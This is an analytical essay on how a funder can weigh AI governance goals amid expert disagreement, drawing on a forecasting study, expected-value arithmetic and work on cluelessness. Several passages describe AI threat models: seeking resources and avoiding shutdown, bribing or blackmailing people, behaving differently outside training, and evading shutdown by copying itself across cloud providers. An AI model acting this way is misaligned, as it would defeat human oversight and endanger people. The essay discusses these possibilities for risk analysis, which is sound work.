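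Philosophers who favour conciliation would expect people who see each other as peers to move much further than this. But the halfway point depends on how the estimates are combined. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 25 percent is about 12.6 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, a common way of combining probabilities, gives about 1.8 percent. A funder that wanted to act on a compromise would first have to choose between these two figures, which differ by a factor of seven.

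Stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The paper reports that the scholars rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. All of them had finished their projects, so the figures exclude people whose collaborations broke down. Still, a funder who pays for a debate about AI should probably expect a better description of the disagreement rather than an end to it.

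### What the two groups disagree about

The sceptics and the concerned group both expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group's median was 88 percent.

The groups differed much more on what would happen next. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could bribe or blackmail people to act for it, or act entirely through computers. They also expected human-level systems to speed up AI research, so that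 much more capable systems would soon follow.

The two groups were closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median for at least one of these outcomes was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. A large part of the dispute is therefore about timing, but not all of it is about timing or whether a few people would survive in remote places. The groups also disagreed about the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent.

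Part of the disagreement is about which outcome needs explaining. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct by 2100. At least one concerned participant argued that many separate things would have to go right for it to survive. To use invented numbers, if a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with a 25 percent chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.25^5, or about 0.1 percent. If safety requires five things to go right, each with a 95 percent chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. These risks are very close to the two groups' starting medians, yet none of the individual probabilities looks absurd. People who debate only the probability of each step may never notice that they have set up the problem in opposite ways.

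The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI system would have. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals tend to develop similar subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system wouldn't need to hate people to pursue these subgoals at their expense. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no strong reason to think it likely. They argued that human extinction would help achieve only a small share of possible goals, that deception and violence have serious drawbacks for a system that uses them, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants answered that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it, and may act very differently outside training.

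These disagreements stemmed from a difference in method. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached most continents, and was more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unprecedented conclusion. Both starting points are defensible, and a funder can't choose between them by checking a fact about AI, because they are partly views about which facts are relevant.

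### The search for evidence that would change minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and then examined four questions for about an hour each. For each event, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers used these estimates and each participant's current forecast of the risk to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen. They could do this because a consistent forecaster's current forecast must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

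A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that evidence will raise their estimate above 1 percent. If they thought so, their current estimate should already be higher.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information". They used this term for the expected change in a person's beliefs, whereas decision theorists normally use it for the expected improvement in a decision. Their figures correspond to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

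H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Score = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

Here U is an existential catastrophe and C is the possible crux. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50 percent. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28 percent if that happens and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. Learning whether it happens would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty on average, which made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

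The table gives the median forecasts for some of the events. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to average out the way one person's forecasts would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
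| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
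| Enforced international agreements pause AI capabilities research for six months | 5% | 9% / 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Yearly corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% / 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% |
| The United States requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would respond strongly to a shift among respected alignment researchers, while the median sceptic wouldn't respond at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable, but it means that members of each group are partly waiting for each other to change their minds, and that counting the people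 on each side overstates the number of independent opinions.

The two groups' lists of top cruxes overlapped only in this shared interest in their peers. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment and the abilities of misaligned systems, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Research that settles one group's main uncertainty may therefore do little to persuade the other. A funder that wants its research to build consensus as well as improve its own decisions would have to ask the doubters in advance what would convince them.

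Some popular topics mattered very little to the forecasts. Neither faster American economic growth (an average of at least 4 percent a year) nor a legal requirement to test AI systems before deployment would change the median forecast in either group. Participants may still have thought testing was useful. They made these forecasts in ten minutes, and a testing law might reassure them while also suggesting that AI had become dangerous enough to need one.

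The organisers also looked for questions whose answers would bring opponents closer together. The best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

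For the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the result would still be modest. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's only to 0.22 percent, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The study combined their forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35 percent of the disagreement.

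The best crux the study found would be expected to remove only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because the concerned group would become less worried if nothing happened. A better question may exist, but the Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that resolves most of their disagreement, since they would already disagree less if they had one. The organisers also didn't ask how participants' views would change if several surprising events happened together, which could shift them more than any one event. With only 22 participants, chance could have changed the ranking of many questions.

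### Whether slower progress is safer

Two of the events in the table are relevant to the first of Muehlhauser's fundamental questions, whether slower AI progress lowers existential risk. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9 percent after a six-month international pause and at 10 percent after a collapse in investment, down from 25 percent initially. The sceptics' median would also fall, to 0.09 percent and 0.05 percent respectively. If progress instead accelerated suddenly, with the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI dropping a hundredfold within a month, the concerned median would rise to 32 percent and the sceptics' to 0.3 percent.

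The forecasts don't show that participants agreed slower is safer. The organisers asked what participants would believe if an event happened, and most seem to have considered everything they could infer from the event. If governments managed to enforce a pause, that would show they took the risk seriously and could cooperate, which is reassuring whether or not the pause itself did any good. Similarly, a collapse in investment might mean that AI had turned out to be disappointing. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore say they can't tell whether participants thought most of these events would themselves raise or lower the risk.

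The 2100 deadline is another problem, because a delay can lower the risk before that date without lowering the total risk. Many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not this century, and a slowdown would make them more confident that the dangerous period lay beyond 2100. Whether a slowdown also lowers the total risk depends on who slows down and what people do with the extra time, and the forecasts don't cover either.

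One concerned participant connected slowing with safety more directly. This person lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 percent during the project, partly because the change in public opinion after GPT-4 made coordination, and a slowdown or stop in capability research, more likely. But this reason concerned whether a slowdown was achievable, and the participant seems to have already thought that it would help.

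When opinion about the pace of AI shifts after a dramatic release or accident, a funder should also ask whether experts have learned anything about the effects of changing that pace. Such an event can show that current systems are more dangerous than people thought, or that politicians are now willing to act, but neither is evidence of what would happen if careful developers slowed down while others continued. An expert who believed that a slowdown would hand the lead to reckless competitors could accept both points and still believe it. Experts who come to favour slowing down have learned about its effects only if they can point to evidence about them, such as how competitors respond or whether developers use extra time for safety work. Otherwise, they may be alarmed, or may have sensibly judged that a goal they already favoured has become possible.

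### What evidence could settle by 2030

Some disputes are about events we can observe within a few years. By the end of 2030 we should know whether evaluators have found that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, whether developers have had to disable an expensive system because it sought power, and whether the United States and China have joined an international body on AI safety. The answers bear most on the sceptics' claim that people will keep AI under control for a long time. A finding that models could survive on their own would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent.

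People may also disagree about what the evidence means once they have it. One sceptic, under the alias James, noted that a model might have the three abilities METR was looking for in only a very weak form, and that discovering them would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some of the concerned participants partly agreed, and would be less worried after such a finding because it would show that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities in time. Others would be more worried, because it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner.

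The wording of a crux also leaves room for argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model could evade shutdown just by renting space from several cloud providers and restarting its copies when someone deleted one, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would take a team of human engineers. A funder planning to change course when a crux resolves would do well to settle such details beforehand, before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

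Other parts of the disagreement cannot be tested before 2030. Nobody can observe whether a system far more capable than humans would develop goals that lead to extinction until such a system exists. Experiments on weaker models provide some evidence, but the two groups disagree about how far to extrapolate from it. They also have no way to test by 2030 how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, or how much to trust an argument with many steps about something that has never happened.

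Each group's track record might help indirectly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters' prediction was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. This is a reason to give somewhat more weight to the experts' views on the speed of AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to trust their views on extinction, because a person can predict correctly that AI will soon be good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The Institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

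It has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, announced in *Introducing LEAP*. Asking the panel repeatedly shows when opinions change, and those changes can be compared with events. One reader of the announcement doubted that experts were calibrated well enough to give informative forecasts of timelines, and suggested asking them how specific interventions would change the risk. Their answers would be more useful for choosing intermediate goals than another estimate of the total risk. Two experts who put the risk at 20 percent and 0.1 percent might agree that securing model weights would cut it by a tenth, while two who both say 20 percent might disagree about whether securing them would help at all.

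## When achieving a goal might do harm

In 2020, Muehlhauser used two goals to illustrate sign uncertainty: tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe, and broadly faster AI development. Achieving either goal could plausibly make the arrival of transformative AI safer or more dangerous.

A company might release a model before testing it properly because its competitors would otherwise overtake it. A law requiring all of them to test could reduce the ground that careful companies lose and keep some dangerous systems from reaching the public. But Open Philanthropy raised the concern that the law wouldn't bind companies abroad, so less careful states could take the lead. To weigh these possibilities, a funder needs to know how much the rules would slow the companies they cover, how far behind foreign competitors are, and whether foreign governments would copy the rules or take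 advantage of them.

Particular rules may be easier to judge than regulation in general. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser later listed chip export controls and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act as arguable examples of concrete progress on worst-case AI risks.

Faster development may both lower and raise the risk of catastrophe, because growth may make cooperation easier while safeguards get less time. If, in a hypothetical case, growth cuts the risk by 2 percentage points and the lost time raises it by between 1 and 3, the net effect could be anything from a one-point reduction to a one-point increase. Because the net effect is a small difference between two larger ones, experts can agree that both mechanisms are real and still disagree about whether faster development raises or lowers the risk.

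Muehlhauser said he encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as its grants to machine learning researchers for technical alignment.

### What a chance of harm costs

Muehlhauser considers a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. He then supposes that the grant has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40 percent chance of doing almost nothing. It would still be twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value would fall to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

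In general, if a grant has probability p of producing a benefit B and probability q of doing equal harm, its expected value is (p − q)B. A funder whose bar is K units should make the grant only if

(p − q)B ≥ K, which means q ≤ p − K/B.

Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that it was still working out what bar to use for its longtermist grants, so this example uses an invented bar of 25 units per $1 million. If p is 0.4 and B is 100, the funder can accept up to a 15 percent chance of harm.

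| Chance of harm (q) | Expected value | Cost per unit | Meets a bar of 25 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,333 | Yes |
| 15% | 25 units | $40,000 | Just |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 | No |
| 40% | 0 units | None | No |

Two careful funders could agree about everything except q and still make opposite decisions. One puts q at 10 percent and makes the grant, while the other puts it at 20 percent and declines, though both think the goal is more likely to help than to harm. If they split the difference, as conciliatory philosophers might advise, they get 15 percent, which is exactly at the bar. Ten percentage points is a small disagreement by the standards of this field. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study began with median risk estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent.

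Some disagreements reduce a grant's expected value more than others. For the grant worth 30 units, moving five percentage points of probability from "no effect" to "harm" lowers its value by 5 units, while moving them from "benefit" to "harm" lowers it by 10, because the expected benefit shrinks as the expected harm grows. The question of whether slower AI progress lowers existential risk is therefore especially troublesome, since an expert who changes their mind about it will reclassify many of the benefits they expected as harms.

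The calculation so far has also assumed that the harm would be no larger than the benefit. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, often argue that a few projects do vastly more good than the rest. Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), which Muehlhauser cited, argues that the same reasoning can support the view that a few projects do vastly more harm. If the possible harm is H, the expected value becomes pB − qH. With the same bar, the funder can tolerate at most a 5 percent chance of a 300-unit harm, or a 1.5 percent chance of a 1,000-unit harm. Few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance in a matter like this.

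### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy was generally willing to take risks. In a 2016 post for the organization, Holden Karnofsky described an approach he called hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he considered them equally promising. One of his historical examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution.

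Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to know what experts thought but didn't defer to them. He would take it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue shared the organisation's view. But when experts disagreed, he thought a funder had to learn enough to judge the arguments and be willing to side with some of them. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise between many people with different perspectives seemed unlikely to produce anything extraordinary.

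In this approach, expert consensus can count slightly against a grant. Karnofsky was wary of ideas that matched conventional wisdom because he wondered why other funders hadn't already paid for them. So Muehlhauser's 2021 remark that Open Philanthropy could do without consensus fit a policy the organisation had held for at least five years.

The expected-value case for hits-based giving assumes that a failed grant loses only the money spent. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post proposing to measure the success rate, describes an approach in which 90 percent of grants have zero impact. If Karnofsky's risky grant instead had a 5 percent chance of causing 5,000 deaths and an 85 percent chance of zero impact, its expected value would drop from 500 deaths prevented to 250. With a 10 percent chance of harm, it would drop to zero. A smaller chance of harm is enough to cancel a less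 likely hit, so a funder who backs long shots should worry more about small chances of harm than one who backs likely successes of the same size.

Karnofsky allowed for harm by suggesting that people consider a project's best and worst plausible outcomes, and use the worst to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. But his historical examples give little help in judging whether a goal would do good or harm, since he said he chose them for the size of their impact, not for whether it was positive. One was the long effort by conservative donors to change the American legal profession, which people will judge very differently depending on their politics. The examples are evidence that philanthropists can sometimes have very large effects, but we can't use them to estimate how often large effects are bad.

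### Whether anyone can supply the probabilities

Such calculations often start from estimates of extinction risk from AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these estimates are mostly guesses, which people take too seriously because they look like measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk can't be based on either similar past cases or a well-understood mechanism. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones because they understand the physics. By contrast, the extinction of other species and the Industrial Revolution are poor guides to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control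 of it, and nobody has a reliable model of either outcome. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero.

Good track records don't solve the problem, because overestimating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which one is better with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy. Someone could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent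 record. Underestimates can worsen a score far more, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range.

They direct this objection at public policy, and accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that asking them to trust a forecaster's number doesn't provide one. A foundation doesn't owe the public the same kind of justification for each grant. But if its intermediate goal is a new law, it is using private money to change public policy, and will eventually have to persuade people who don't share its probability estimates.

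The objection also reaches further than forecasts of the total risk. Roughly, the value of a risk-reducing goal is

total risk × expected fraction of the risk removed × badness of a catastrophe − cost.

If achieving the goal would on balance make a catastrophe more likely, the fraction is negative, and a higher total risk makes the goal worse. Experts could therefore agree on the total risk and be no closer to agreeing on whether the goal would help or harm. One reader of the essay similarly argued that policymakers need an estimate of an intervention's effects, which a general forecast of doom doesn't provide. But that estimate is open to the same objection as the general forecast, because there are no past transitions in which to count how often regulation helped.

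Another reader replied that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a claim about how a policy affects an unprecedented event. They promised to argue for it in a later essay. Without a separate argument, their doubts about forecasting apply to that claim as much as to the opposite one.

Break-even analysis avoids part of the difficulty by calculating how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, which doesn't require knowing the exact risk. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost 100,000 units. If the policy costs 10 units, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1 percent, so the tournament's median superforecaster (0.38 percent) and median AI expert (3 percent) should both support it. If it costs 1,000 units, the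 risk would have to exceed 10 percent, and both should oppose it. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the policy costs between 38 and 300 units.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates. They add that the policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This stricter test would rule out a cheap precaution whose only benefit was to reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe.

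The same method works for the chance of harm. The funder in the earlier example only needs to know whether q is below 15 percent. If determined critics can't make a case that harm is more than 5 percent likely, the grant is a reasonable bet. If well-informed estimates run from 5 to 30 percent, the funder at least knows that it needs a better estimate of q.

### Why the best-looking goal tends to disappoint

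Funders introduce a further error when they compare many goals and choose those with the highest estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that an option chosen this way should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if someone has overestimated it.

Muehlhauser wrote an introduction to this problem in 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It includes a textbook example in which every option is worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will appear to be worth about 0.85, and the best-looking of 30 about 2. For 53 options, the number of goals in Rethink Priorities' survey, it is about 2.3. This is more dangerous when it is unclear whether an option would help or do harm.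 If all 30 options were slightly harmful, with a true value of −0.5, the best-looking one would still appear to be worth about 1.5.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about such an option before analysing it. In the simplest case, where the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted estimate is

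m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here V is the original estimate, m is the prior average, τ is the standard deviation of true values around that average, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the more it shrinks towards the average.

Suppose goals of a certain kind are worth 5 units per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of 15. An ambitious treaty is estimated to be worth 40 units, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 20. A modest reporting rule is estimated to be worth 32, and the error has a standard deviation of only 5. After adjusting for these errors, the treaty is worth 17.6 units and the reporting rule 29.3. If the funder requires at least 25 units, it should pay for the reporting rule and decline the treaty, although the treaty looked better at first.

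Expert disagreement gives a rough measure of σ. If capable people working independently produce estimates that are typically 20 units apart, a funder has no good reason to think its own estimate is accurate to within 5. It should shrink that estimate heavily, even if it can't tell who is right. Experts' disagreement doesn't reveal errors they share, so the true error may be larger.

The choice of prior is the weakest part of the remedy, and one reader of Muehlhauser's post found it unclear which prior to use in such cases. If the true values of these goals had a standard deviation of 40 instead of 15, the treaty's adjusted value would be 33 units and the reporting rule's 31.6, so the treaty would clear the bar and rank first again. Nobody has measured how much good past AI governance goals did, so two funders can easily start with different priors. Shrinking also can't correct for a harm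 that nobody thought of, because the estimate of noise doesn't include it.

### When the evidence fits no single probability

Philosophers have asked whether some long-run effects are so hard to predict that no particular probability is justified. Greaves begins *Cluelessness* with a less serious version of the problem. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which children those people conceive, and therefore everything those children do. These consequences could easily outweigh the help, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. But for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible one has walking past her lead to the dictator. The two possibilities are equally probable, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping.

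Greaves finds what she calls complex cluelessness much harder to dismiss. It arises when we have reasons to think one option would have systematically better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent, but saving children also affects the size of the population for generations. Serious people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and this effect could be larger than the benefit the evaluators count. So malaria funders face some of the same uncertainty about long-run effects as AI funders, even though they can count cases.

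Faster AI development seems to be a clear case of complex cluelessness. The arguments from economic growth and from lost time are different in kind, and there is no agreed way to measure them on the same scale. Both are inconclusive, but that doesn't make their conclusions equally probable, so a funder can't assume they cancel out.

Greaves explores the option of using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance of benefit between 35 and 45 percent and any chance of equal harm between 5 and 30 percent. A grant with 100 units at stake then has an expected value between 5 and 40 units. It is expected to do more good than harm on every combination in the set, but whether it clears a bar of 25 units depends on the combination.

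Greaves considers several rules for such cases. The most permissive allows any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the funder may either make the grant or spend the money on something worth 25 units. The strictest forbids an option if any alternative is better on at least one of the probabilities, which rules out both. The rule she finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but it leaves the funder without an answer. Ranges are more useful for eliminating options. A goal worth between 28 and 35 units beats the 25-unit alternative whichever probability in the set is right, while one worth between −20 and 15 never does.

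A range like this differs from a spread of weighted estimates. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to present the whole distribution because he thinks averages are misleading. For a single grant whose value is proportional to the risk, the expected value still depends only on the average. The shape of the distribution matters if the funder can learn more before spending the money.

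Greaves doesn't claim that complex cluelessness is a decisive problem. She accepts that orthodox Bayesians may be right that a rational person settles on some probabilities and acts on them. She also points out that choosing a job, having children and going to war all have the same structure, and most people make such decisions without being paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

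A foundation can't avoid this uncertainty by declining to support a regulation, because companies, officials and other donors will then shape the outcome without it, and the long-run effects of that are uncertain too. Cluelessness concerns how making the grant compares with declining it, so it doesn't favour making the grant either. A funder who thought benefit and equal harm were equally likely would calculate an expected value of zero, which is below any positive funding bar, and should use the money elsewhere.

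The bar is an estimate of how much good the money would do elsewhere. If the alternative is bed nets, that estimate includes the uncertain population effects that Greaves describes, so the funder is comparing two uncertain options rather than a doubtful grant and a guaranteed 25 units.

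## Deciding whether to act now or study the question further

A funder that can't tell whether a goal would do good or harm can pay for research before it decides. Open Philanthropy did some of this research through worldview investigations, long studies that each give a best-guess quantitative answer to a fundamental question. Muehlhauser's *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022) explains the approach and gives examples of suitable questions, including when people will build transformative AI, how hard alignment will be, and which theories of victory are most desirable and feasible. An investigation can also cover a single consideration if it should noticeably change the answer to one of these questions.

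### How much study a fundamental question takes

Open Philanthropy's five main reports on when transformative AI will arrive run to about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages. Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness and which beings matter morally is about 485 pages, and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about 90. Of these examples, Muehlhauser links only the consciousness report, which wasn't about AI, to a particular funding decision. The report helped persuade Open Philanthropy to expand its animal welfare grants to cover fish.

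These questions are broad and open-ended, and answering one means drawing conclusions about many different things with very little hard evidence. Muehlhauser advises researchers to tackle the question directly and commit to a number, even though it will be unjustified in many ways and they will revise it later. He also tells them to share rough drafts early and to leave a topic once more work is unlikely to change the approximate answer. A funder has to decide something, so a rough probability with the reasoning laid out is more useful to it than a careful refusal to guess, though an academic referee might object to much of this advice.

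Estimates of existential risk from AI are provisional. Carlsmith's report split the argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe into six premises and gave each a rough probability. His overall estimate was about 5 percent by 2070 when he made it in April 2021, and above 10 percent by May 2022. He had warned in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post announcing his work, that his views were rough and unstable and weren't Open Philanthropy's. A report like this is useful mainly because readers can see which premise they reject, but a funder can't use it to determine whether an export control or a testing law would lower the risk. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have more direct uses, since a ten-year programme to train officials would do little good if the technology is five years away.

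In a footnote, Muehlhauser added that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically contribute little to strategic understanding. He thought even good ones can't be thorough enough to persuade people or solid enough for others to build on. He learned more from efforts that took one to five years of full-time work, such as OpenAI's papers on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more data and computing power.

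One reader found this a large and slightly odd claim. The reader argued that research normally advances through narrow papers, which a community criticises and combines into a bigger picture. Someone who publishes the pieces first also gets feedback along the way and can decide later whether a long report is worth writing. Muehlhauser conceded that progress can be incremental, but said that in his experience this almost never works when different authors build on each other's short papers, because a newcomer lacks the context and unwritten knowledge that a single author or team carries from one paper to the next.

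The reader seems to be right about page counts. Carlsmith's report, one of Muehlhauser's own examples of a worldview investigation, is under 100 pages. Muehlhauser's point about continuity is more persuasive, although he supports it only with his own impression. A single author also carries the same blind spots from one paper to the next, which is a good reason to publish the pieces early even if one person writes them all.

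### Whether ordinary planning methods would be faster

In his 2021 post, Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, including him, had tried for years to clarify which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, without obviously making much progress. A reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions thought this work was both neglected and fairly tractable, and recommended methods already used in fields such as forestry, technology policy and risk management.

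In scenario planning, planners describe several quite different futures, ask how each goal would turn out in each, and look for goals that do well in most. Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. Planners list what has to be true for the plan to work, pick out the assumptions that are both important and fragile, and choose warning signs to watch for. A plan to secure model weights, for example, might assume that the leading developers will use their lead to make AI safer. If they respond to a growing lead by cutting back on testing, the plan is failing even if nobody has stolen the weights.

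The reader had used such methods and said it hadn't been difficult. He derived some specific policies from his goal of equipping people who have influence over AI to decide well, including clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software, and regulation that experts design around outcomes. He later added that decision makers need good incentives and the freedom to act, as well as good information.

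The reader wanted goals that seemed likely to do more good than harm, while Muehlhauser wanted research that was probably correct, convincing to others, and thorough enough to guide action. Planning methods can produce a list of goals quickly, and the field would have been better off with a public one in 2021. But these methods depend on judgements about the fundamental questions. Two planners who disagree about whether slower AI progress is safer can fill in the same table of scenarios and reach opposite conclusions about a moratorium.

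Muehlhauser's main evidence that the work is hard is that private research had rarely persuaded doubters. This is in tension with his view that Open Philanthropy didn't need expert consensus, because if it could act without agreement, research that persuaded only Open Philanthropy might have been enough. The failure to persuade others matters mainly because it suggests the research might be wrong, just as disagreement between equally informed people suggests that one of them might be.

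### When a study is worth the delay

A funder can weigh research against delay by calculating its value of information, in the decision theorist's sense of the expected improvement in a decision. Suppose a goal has a 60 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value of acting now is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units.

Now suppose the funder can first commission a study that gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, whether the goal is good or bad. The funder will go ahead only if the study is favourable. There is a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 percent chance that the goal is good and the study supports it, and a 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent chance that the goal is bad and the study supports it anyway. In the remaining 45 percent of cases the funder does nothing. The expected value is therefore

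0.45 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 35 units,

and the value of information is 35 − 20 = 15 units. All of it comes from the cases in which the study stops the funder from acting. After an unfavourable result the goal has only a one-in-three chance of being good, so going ahead would have an expected value of −33 units.

If waiting for the study shrinks all the goal's effects by a share d, the funder gets 35 × (1 − d) instead of 35. Waiting is better when

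35 × (1 − d) > 20, which means d < 15/35, or about 43 percent.

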